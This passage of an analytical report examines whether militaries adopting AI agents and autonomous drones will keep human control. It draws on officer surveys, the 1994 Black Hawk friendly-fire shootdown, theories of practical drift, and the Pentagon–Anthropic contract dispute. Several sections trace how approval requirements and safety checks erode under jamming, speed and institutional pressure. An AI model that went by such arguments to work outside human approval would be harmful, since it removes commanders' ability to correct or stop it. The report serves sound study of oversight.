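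The digitization that had shaped these attitudes had gone badly. The Army was on its third attempt at digital command and control, a program called LAND 200, which included software for tracking friendly units. Most units' radios could not carry enough data, so the positions shown were out of date and sometimes misleading. Some officers ignored the system or switched it off. Others complained that digital tools had swollen headquarters and weakened mission command. Under that doctrine, a commander sets the objective and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it, but a headquarters that can watch every unit is tempted to direct them all.

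The gradual change that Neads and colleagues describe built on this system. For instance, the Army hired Microsoft to develop a tool that transcribes spoken radio messages. The tool addressed a known weakness of the older system without changing who held command.

One officer's account of a major exercise in 2017 complicates this hopeful view. The commander ordered headquarters staff to use the digital system even though they could not make it work properly. They used it to brief the commander and did the real work by other means. The staff had resisted the system and kept their own judgment, but oversight still failed because the commander had a false idea of how the headquarters was working.

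### How far US officers trust AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey of students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will draw future generals and admirals. *Trust But Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account for the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 high-quality responses. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale, where 0.5 is neutral.

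| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision in the survey | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Under international regulation | 0.67 |
| Under US regulation | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers preferred shared control to full autonomy or manual operation. Their trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. Competition made little difference, as officers trusted the technology about as much whether China, Russia or an ally had also adopted it. That matters for the hopeful view because fear of a rival is one of the most common reasons for expecting caution to erode.

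But moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered trust by only 0.09, roughly a third of a point on the original five-point scale, and fully autonomous systems still scored above neutral. Raising civilian deaths from the lowest to the highest level lowered trust by 0.31. These officers seem to care a good deal more about what a system does than about who controls it, and many of them might well trust a fully autonomous weapon with a record of killing fewer civilians. Lushenko also defines trust as an expectation that a technology will perform reliably. Officers can still closely supervise a system they trust, or use one they distrust because they are ordered to.

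The survey has other limits. It used a convenience sample, and nobody answering it was tired or under fire. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios described technology that Army forces use in the field.

In November 2023 Lushenko put similar questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers, and got less reassuring answers. According to the Modern War Institute account, the cadets trusted AI more than their future commanders did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission.

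In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how cadets respond to a machine's advice. (Horowitz also developed adoption-capacity theory.) In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

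The cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. In the easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer by looking carefully, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent.

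This is the best evidence that military education might protect judgment, but education may not be the cause. The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians no matter who or what advised them, so part of the difference may be greater trust in their own perception. They also took the test three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had become familiar. The experiment also could not detect the opposite error, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm.

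Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing tests, while civilians switched at about the same rate in both cases. But the cadets had only a description to go on. It is sensible for an officer to trust tested software, but the officer depends on someone else having tested it well, and the Pentagon cut its testing office sharply in 2025.

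### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and a former Army aviation officer, examines what slows the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as the main case. Steckler draws on experience in the Army and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defense industry and universities. This evidence is useful for understanding how a barrier works, but it cannot show how common the barrier is. Steckler sorts the barriers into eight overlapping kinds and forecasts how a major war would affect them.

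| Barrier | An example from Steckler | Forecast for a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object detection runs about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the lab | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Officers hesitate to sideline the aircraft on which they built careers | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator program promised thousands of drones and had delivered hundreds by its deadline | Shrinks quickly |
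| Political obstacles | Congress blocks the retirement of an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | US manufacturers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | The worst shortages last |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout's six years of trials | Speeds up, above some minimum of safety |
| Integration | Units need new training, doctrine and ways to share airspace | Remains hard, whatever the urgency |
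| Oversight constraints | Pilots wait for permission to strike | Human approval continues, unless war becomes far larger and faster |

Steckler uses "oversight constraints" to mean the human decisions that slow a mission, and counts them, along with testing, among the barriers that should be "modernized, not eliminated". Steckler recommends that the Pentagon hire people to attack its own systems by fooling sensors and corrupting training data, build more test ranges, and give soldiers an anonymous way to report equipment that fails. It should also preserve clear human accountability for the use of force.

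The argument is practical as well as moral. Soldiers avoid equipment they do not trust, so if the Pentagon skips testing to speed up adoption, it may end up with software that nobody uses or that gets its own people killed. If Steckler is right, even someone who cares only about speed has a reason to pay for testers.

### Does delay protect control?

Most of these barriers have little to do with human control. A battery shortage, for example, delays a drone's use but doesn't help anyone understand or stop it. Delay protects people only if someone uses the time to test the system, train its users or write rules for it.

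Friction is also weakest in software, where AI agents are spreading fastest. Steckler notes that software is simpler to build and scale than drones. The barriers that held back Replicator did not stop the military from using software to process targets faster. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000.

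Leaders can quickly loosen even the approval requirements that give humans control. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The law of armed conflict was much the same in both wars, but leaders had chosen different rules of engagement. If leaders find the longer wait intolerable, they can choose rules that shorten it.

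Officers' dislike of new technology is also an unreliable safeguard. Neads and colleagues found that much of the skepticism among Australian officers concerned the Army's ability to make digital systems work. Officers broadly agreed that faster operations were desirable, even when they doubted that AI would deliver them. An officer who objects to software because it is slow and unreliable no longer has a reason to object once it becomes fast and reliable, even though officers may still be unable to question it.

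The same institutional habits can also keep a bad system in service. Steckler describes a military that resists new methods but, after adopting one, "sticks stubbornly to its chosen course". The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, years after it was clear that the pairing added little in combat. Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence and reports of success, and a lack of channels for junior leaders to object. The same could happen with AI. If an army adopts a flawed targeting agent after years of effort, the officers whose promotions depended on that effort will be reluctant to hear that it doesn't work.

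Officers can have good judgment and still fail to prevent errors. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case a well-trained lieutenant would err by following them. Theo Lipsky, in the collection from the Modern War Institute, worries about a single model spreading across an army. Mission command is meant to draw on the ingenuity of many subordinates, but officers who all consult the same model may receive the same advice, with the same mistakes. They may also discount what they see themselves because a computer's answer seems dispassionate.

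### The reply

People can expect military institutions to keep humans in control without defending every delay in adopting autonomous systems. Steckler wants to remove most of the barriers to adoption, but expects human control to survive because commanders will still have to answer for the use of force. Steckler argues that even in a total war, no commander would field equipment that put friendly troops at unacceptable risk. Senior leaders can order a system into service, but they cannot easily make a unit rely on it. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that with cheap drones, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

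That is a real form of control, and it can outlast formal testing. It works best when the user can see the failure and suffers from it. A drone crew knows when its drone has crashed, but an officer who approves a building from a list hundreds of miles away may never learn that it was a clinic. Civilian deaths reduced trust more than anything else in Lushenko's survey, but the scenarios included the number of civilians killed. In a real headquarters, somebody has to find out how many died and then convince whoever has the authority to switch off the software to do so.

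## The view that adoption will weaken human control

Commanders who want to stay in charge of AI agents may still give up control a little at a time, because each concession solves a real problem. Some people who expect this are alarmed. Others, including a retired general and a former Air Force secretary, think a force that refuses every concession will lose its next war, and want to prepare for these concessions.

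### From a jammed radio to a new routine

The argument begins with an enemy jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A commander can have the drone turn back and abandon the mission, or let it continue on its own. Suppose the commander allows drones to continue only if they lose contact in the last minute of an attack. The enemy faces the same problem and makes the same choice, so its drones also attack without waiting for a person's approval. A force that still requires a person to approve each strike then tends to shoot second.

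Approval then becomes the bottleneck. An officer who needs five minutes to check a target properly can check 12 an hour. If software proposes 60 an hour, the headquarters can ignore 48 of them, find four more qualified officers, or have the one officer spend a minute on each. Commanders who are losing will be tempted to approve whole classes of target in advance. Doctrine writers then make this practice official, and new officers learn it as the normal way to fight and use it even when communications are not being jammed.

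David Petraeus, who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan made a forceful version of this argument in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026), writing that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". Ukrainian operators already launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes, so success depends on what they programmed beforehand. Petraeus and Flanagan expect the next machines to work on their own from launch, in formations as large as a battalion that keep attacking when jamming cuts off a whole sector. Such a formation would not have to wait while staff brief options, commanders deliberate and subordinates relay orders.

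Most of Petraeus and Flanagan's article is about redesigning command to keep human control. Before a mission, the commander would set its boundaries, time limit, permitted targets, forbidden actions and conditions for aborting, and would decide what the machines should do in unforeseen situations. While communication links worked, people would monitor the machines and could recall them. People would also still make the decisions about escalation and about whether a strike serves a political purpose. In May, Petraeus and Flanagan responded to a $54.6 billion budget request for autonomous warfare by warning that the money would be wasted without doctrine, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026).

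One of Petraeus and Flanagan's examples also shows how control could weaken. A commander might let machines strike armored vehicles in a certain corridor but require human confirmation within 500 meters of a hospital or school. The main reason for having such machines is that they can operate when communications are jammed, but a jammed machine can't request confirmation. It would have to hold its fire near the hospital, and an enemy who noticed would park its tanks there. The commander would then face pressure to shrink the 500-meter zone. Petraeus and Flanagan do not suggest doing so, and a disciplined commander could refuse, but a pessimist expects that some commander will agree after enough losses.

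Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, said in December 2023, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He thought people could watch the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene. That same month, Defense One (2023) quoted him as wanting a way to hold people accountable for what AI does. In July 2026, he advised letting AI decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, but only after testing had given good reason for confidence, according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). He would therefore keep accountability as a part of oversight but give up the ability to correct a system while it is acting.

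The same reasoning has reached US policy. In an AI strategy memo of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend.) Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and asked for new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", but the memo names no measure of reliability. The memo mainly weakens the institutions that test and review software before commanders use it, and contains no instruction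 for commanders to stop approving strikes.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists, but warns that believing in one could still lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

### Pressures from inside the organization

Armed forces may also give up more control than the threat requires, partly because of the preference for attack that Posen described. Software that finds targets quickly suits that preference, while a pause for approval feels like giving the initiative back to the enemy. Officers who think this way may overrate speed and remove too many checks.

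The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different reason for pessimism in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, where one event sets off the next before people can step in. Handling complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but handling tight coupling requires strict central rules, and an organization has trouble providing both. Connecting AI agents can increase both complexity and coupling. If one agent updates a database, a second ranks targets from it and a third assigns drones, an error by the first can reach the drones before anyone reads the database.

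Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida. The false alarm occurred because a training tape simulating such an attack was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan found that a good safety record can conceal many near misses, that extra safeguards sometimes create new ways to fail, and that organizations protecting their reputations learn poorly from mistakes. Proponents of the rival high-reliability theory cite aircraft carriers, where constant training and a readiness to halt operations keep very dangerous work fairly safe. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), research on the safety of military technology still draws on this debate. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, from the Washington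 think tank CNAS, applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and treats some failures as inevitable.

Control can also weaken without an enemy's interference or anyone deciding to weaken it. Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, called this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, describes Snook's model as a cycle. Designers write rules for the worst case, with many groups checking one another. Daily work rarely needs all those checks, so each group finds shortcuts, which work for months and become normal. When a rare event then requires the groups to act together, each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

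### The Black Hawk shootdown of April 14, 1994

Snook developed the idea from a disaster over Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. Fighters patrolled this no-fly zone while controllers in an AWACS, a large radar plane, directed traffic. Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials to Kurdish villages. Commanders had designed the rules to slow any confrontation, but by 1994 people were no longer working according to them. The details below are from GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, and from Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

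| Intended procedure | Practice by April 1994 | Effect on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | Helicopters could go in first, under an exception that nobody had explained to the fighter pilots | F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft |
| Aircraft switch to the zone's radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency used outside it | Helicopter crews could not hear the fighters |
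| The controller for approaching aircraft hands them to the controller for the zone | The first controller kept the helicopters, which seldom flew far inside | The zone's controller did not know they were there |
| The daily flight order lists flying times | For helicopters it said only "as required" | F-15 pilots had no helicopter schedule |
| Pilots report unidentified aircraft to a command officer on the AWACS | A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to stop an intercept | The pilots fired without asking |

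Two Black Hawks entered the zone, reported to the AWACS, and landed at Zakhu, near the border. They then took off for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The controller did not recognize the code name for Irbil and did not look it up. The AWACS crew was working together for the first time. Two experienced people were aboard to help, but one was on a break in the galley and the other was napping.

About an hour after the helicopters first entered the zone, two F-15s followed. Mountains had just hidden the helicopters from the AWACS radar, and their symbol had disappeared from the controllers' screens. Two minutes later the lead F-15 pilot detected a slow, low aircraft, sent it an electronic query and got no friendly reply. The pilot reported the contact, and a controller answered that the AWACS showed nothing there. A second kind of query got a friendly response for about one second and then none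 for four or five. When the pilot reported again, a controller confirmed a radar return at that spot but did not mention that it might be friendly.

The accident board said the first query failed because the helicopters were transmitting the code for aircraft outside the zone. GAO concluded that the F-15s should have received a response anyway, and nobody has fully explained why they did not.

Each F-15 pilot then flew past the helicopters once, too fast and too far away to see their markings. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their sides, which the pilots' training pictures did not show. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew, and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", which according to later testimony meant only that two helicopters were in sight. The lead pilot announced the attack, checked the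 code once more and fired. The wingman shot down the second helicopter. All 26 people aboard the two helicopters died.

People were in the loop throughout. Two pilots saw the targets directly. An officer with authority to stop them was listening, but expected them to ask before firing and did not realize how quickly they would act. The controls failed even though no software chose the targets and no enemy jammed the radios.

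It is less clear how much of this was drift. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes. Leveson and colleagues agree that local practice had moved away from the rules, but note that nobody had written procedures for AWACS crews handling helicopters, so those crews had little to drift from. GAO puts more weight on discipline. After the incident a week earlier, the director of operations had told the F-15 pilots' representative that the command officer's word was final, although GAO could not confirm that the wingman was at that meeting. Officials also suspected that the pilots hurried because F-16s would soon arrive and might get the kill. Ignoring a rule that superiors have just repeated is what Feaver would call shirking rather than drift, and the remedy is better detection and punishment.

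### When speed matters

Some tasks leave only seconds to act. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that crews of the Patriot and Aegis air-defense systems have long been able to switch them to fully automatic operation when an attack comes too quickly, or with too many missiles, for a person to respond. A strike on a fixed target, such as a headquarters building, can usually wait an hour. Even in combat, people can wrongly believe they must act quickly. Officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots had no need to hurry, and one expert suggested that a Hind helicopter posed little threat to an F-15 in flight.

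Slower decisions don't always make a force less effective. From 2009, allied forces in Afghanistan took more care to learn what normal civilian life looked like around a target before attacking. CNA (2018), a US research organization, found that such measures reduced civilian casualties "with no apparent cost to mission effectiveness". But those forces controlled the air, and the Taliban could not jam their drones. The finding is good evidence about counterinsurgency, but weak evidence about a war between two well-equipped armies.

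Jamming is a stronger argument than speed for letting machines act without human approval, because it applies even when there is plenty of time. A drone may circle over an empty road for an hour, but its operator can't reach it if the link is down. The argument is also narrower, because it justifies letting a machine continue when contact fails, but not skipping approval in a headquarters where communications work. Engineers can sometimes remove the problem, for instance with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect.

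The pessimists are right only if autonomy spreads from cases where human control is hard to maintain to cases where it is easy. "It's a slippery slope," Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at a Washington think tank, said in Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026). Yet automated air defense existed for decades without automated attack becoming routine. In The Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski writes that there is no evidence of any country using an AI weapon without a human in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with Petraeus and Flanagan's estimate that thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, unless Ropelewski counts the person who launches the drone. By either account, such drones are still few compared with the millions that people fly remotely.

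### Weapons that commanders cannot predict

Commanders dislike equipment that surprises them, which should limit how much control they give up. Even Kendall asks for proof that the software does exactly what its designers intended. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that the public tends to fear weapons as if they acted alone, when armed forces use them within a larger process for deciding when to use force. It concludes that the real risk from the commonly discussed dangers is low.

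The 1994 case shows the risk of relying on that larger process. Nearly all the equipment worked as its makers intended, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted afterward that there were human, procedural and technical safeguards, but these failed in combination. The task force commander was conscientious about checking. He often flew as a passenger on the helicopters and believed the AWACS was monitoring them well. He also flew F-16s, and that squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedules, so he assumed the F-15 pilots had them too.

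A commander who insists on predictable weapons can therefore still be surprised. Testing a single drone or agent shows how that system behaves, but gives much less evidence of how it will behave alongside five other systems and a staff that has stopped reading the alerts. Better testing of whole headquarters would help, and high-reliability theorists would expect it to help a lot. But such testing is slow, and the January memo puts slow work of this kind under pressure.

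### Whether a failure restores the rules

Snook's cycle suggests that a disaster stops drift only temporarily. Bisbey explains that organizations respond by adding rules, which widens the gap between procedure and daily work and starts the drift again.

Corrections began within 24 hours of the shootdown. Commanders restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters, listed Black Hawk flight times in the daily order, put compatible radios in the helicopters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. One Air Force team made about 140 recommendations. The Air Force retrained and recertified every AWACS crew by October 1994, and had 40 crews by August 1996, up from 28. The additional crews reduced each crew's time away, which addressed one reason people had been cutting corners. Yet a second team assessed the operation in October 1995 and made another 166 recommendations. The new recommendations could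 mean that the problems had persisted, or only that the inspectors were thorough.

The warnings before the accident led to much less change. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios only after 26 people had died. The victims were officers and officials of the United States and its allies, along with Kurdish representatives, and everyone knew within hours who had killed them. A mistaken strike on strangers far away may leave it unclear who killed them and create much less pressure for change.

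### Evidence that would count against the pessimists

An early step in the forecast would fail if a force under heavy jamming kept its drones programmed to hold fire near civilians when they lose contact, even though it missed targets as a result. The forecast would also be weaker if commanders withdrew wartime permissions once the jamming stopped, or if headquarters that received more targets from software hired enough reviewers to keep spending the same time on each one. If a force that kept requiring human approval beat a faster opponent, that would be evidence against Petraeus and Flanagan's claim about who loses, although one war has too many causes to settle it.

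Drift is harder to disprove, because from the outside a drifting unit looks much like one that is doing well. Bisbey notes that everything researchers know about drift comes from studying accidents. Investigators rarely study units that kept to their procedures for years or whose shortcuts did no harm, so the known cases probably make drift look more common and more dangerous than it is. Inspectors could correct for this by visiting ordinary units a few years after they adopt AI agents and comparing what people do with what the manual requires. If practice mostly matched the manual, with no recent disaster to explain it, the case for drift would be much weaker.

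## The view that control will move to other people

The hopeful and pessimistic forecasts are both about how much control will remain with the people who carry out and approve a strike. A third group thinks this is the wrong thing to measure, because when software takes over a step in an attack, some of the operator's control passes to whoever decided how the software would carry out that step. An engineer who raises the standard of evidence the software requires affects every attack that any unit makes with it, whereas an operator who calls off an attack affects only that one.

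People who decide in advance may also decide better. A commander planning next week's operation has time to consult a lawyer, check a map for schools and reconsider. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had full direct control, yet they shot down two friendly helicopters. On this view, a force can move decisions from operators to other people without losing overall control, provided that those people can find out what the system does, correct it and answer for it.

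### Machines predict, people decide what matters

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, gave this view an economic basis in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether an object in an image is a missile launcher. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgment, their word for deciding how much each outcome is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, just as people want more milk when coffee gets cheaper and they drink more of it.

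A simplified example shows the division of labor. Software estimates the probability *p* that an object is a launcher. A person has to judge the benefit *B* of destroying a real launcher and the harm *H* of hitting something else. If nothing else mattered, an attack would be worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (B + H).

A commander who thinks a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good should want the software to be more than 90 percent sure. If a mistake is only four times as bad, 80 percent is enough. Better software improves the estimate of *p*, but it can't settle whether nine or four is right. (Real commanders also have legal duties that this sum leaves out.)

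Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that machines can safely take over tasks where the data are good and people agree on what they want, as in some routine logistics. Where the data are good but the aims are disputed, software should advise and people should decide. Where the data are bad and the aims are disputed, people have to do the work themselves. The dangerous case is "premature automation", in which the goal looks clear but the data are bad, so the machine acts on wrong information with high confidence. War produces a lot of bad data because enemies hide and lie. They therefore expect forces that adopt AI to become more complicated, with more people managing data and settling aims, and expect enemies to attack both.

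The weak point is that judgment can become more valuable without anyone supplying more of it. The argument explains why a sensible force would invest in judgment, but a force that rewards speed might leave the 90 percent setting where the manufacturer put it.

### Up, down, sideways and out

That setting is a useful thing to follow, because at least four groups of people can change what it does.

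Control moves up the chain of command when commanders set targets and limits before a mission, as Petraeus and Flanagan propose for drones that will lose their radio links. A general who sets the threshold for a whole theater of war controls far more strikes than any pilot. But limits set in advance cover only what somebody foresaw, and the general can't know that a school bus will stop beside a launcher three days later. A general who sees results only in summary may also never learn that a limit was wrong.

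Control moves down the chain of command when small units adapt the software. Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) describes how units use their computers in practice, and draws partly on Lindsay's service with a special operations task force in western Iraq. Official systems seldom fit the problem exactly, so people in the field patch them, connect them in unplanned ways and write their own tools. For example, part-time Air Force pilots worked with engineers at Georgia Tech to develop FalconView, a mapping program for ordinary PCs, because the official flight-planning system was cumbersome. FalconView then spread through the services. Ukraine's Delta software also began with volunteers.

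Lindsay argues that such adaptation works well when the problem keeps changing and users understand it, but that many local fixes can leave units unable to work together. In Iraq, the task force had built its databases and routines around raids, so its staff became very good at finding people to capture or kill and paid less attention to the tribal politics the campaign depended on. A drone unit that keeps missing launchers might lower the threshold from 90 to 80 percent for good local reasons, without telling the general who chose 90.

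Engineers and testers gain control outside the chain of command because they determine what "90 percent sure" means. If they tested the software on clear images of desert, a score of 90 percent might be right only 70 percent of the time over a wooded town in the rain. A general's 90 percent threshold would then allow three times as many mistakes as intended, although nobody had changed it.

Control moves to companies when armed forces buy models they could not build themselves. The company chooses the training data, decides what the model should refuse to do, and trains the next version, which may score the same image differently. It can also attach conditions to the sale. A government can reduce its dependence by acquiring rights in the software, and the Pentagon published a guide to doing so in August 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes how the strategy for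 acquiring those rights went from coherent to conflicted within months, as the Pentagon fell out with a major supplier.

### Competence against control

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that governments must trade off the competence of private experts against control over them. Close supervision interferes with the independence that makes these experts useful, but experts left alone may neglect what the state needs, build what it doesn't want or sell to its rivals. Governments are under pressure to give experts more freedom when technology changes rapidly, and to take control when competition with other states is strong. Johansen and Kruck combine the two pressures and compare the results with US policy on autonomous weapons.

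| Technical change | Competition between states | Expected approach | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Build skills jointly with companies | 1990s: DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, works with universities and firms |
| Strong | Moderate | Light rules and self-regulation | 2000s to mid-2010s: prizes for driverless vehicles; company ethics principles |
| Moderate | Strong | Build skills inside the state | Mid to late 2010s: a joint AI center and larger in-house research budgets |
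| Strong | Strong | Binding rules for companies, with penalties | Early 2020s: approved lists of drones; bans on exporting AI chips to China |

Each approach disappointed officials and helped lead to the next. During the period of light rules, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Pentagon leaders struggled to oversee the work, and the program was canceled. When the Pentagon tried to build its own skills, companies outbid it for talented people. The Navy changed its requirements for a carrier-based combat drone so often that it ended up with a refueling aircraft. Johansen and Kruck also show that party politics doesn't explain these shifts well, since the effort to build skills inside the state peaked under a Republican president.

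The fit is weaker than it looks in the table. There are only four periods for the four combinations, all in one country. Johansen and Kruck rate technical change in the later 2010s as moderate, based mainly on patent counts and trends in computing power, but in those years AI first beat a top Go champion and researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also place the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in the in-house period, though the Pentagon first issued it in 2012.

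In this theory, "control" means the state's control over its suppliers. A government could have complete control over a company and use that control to remove every limit on what the company's software does. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about this difference between controlling a company and limiting its software.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that neither side disputes. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not regard these terms as a danger. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after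 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

In the fall of 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy memo required similar language in every Pentagon AI contract.

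Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's leading models were not reliable enough to power them. He also objected that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore permit some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

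The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say in lawful operations. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms", its spokesman said in a statement that Common Dreams published. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also had two specific complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

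On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from Pentagon work, or invoke a law that compels companies to supply essential goods. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Both allowed the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and US forces kept using it in the war with Iran. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

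Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and she blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

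The appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the other case on September 25, upholding the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law in that case has a broader definition, which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no off switch for Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

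On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, the label under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

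### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

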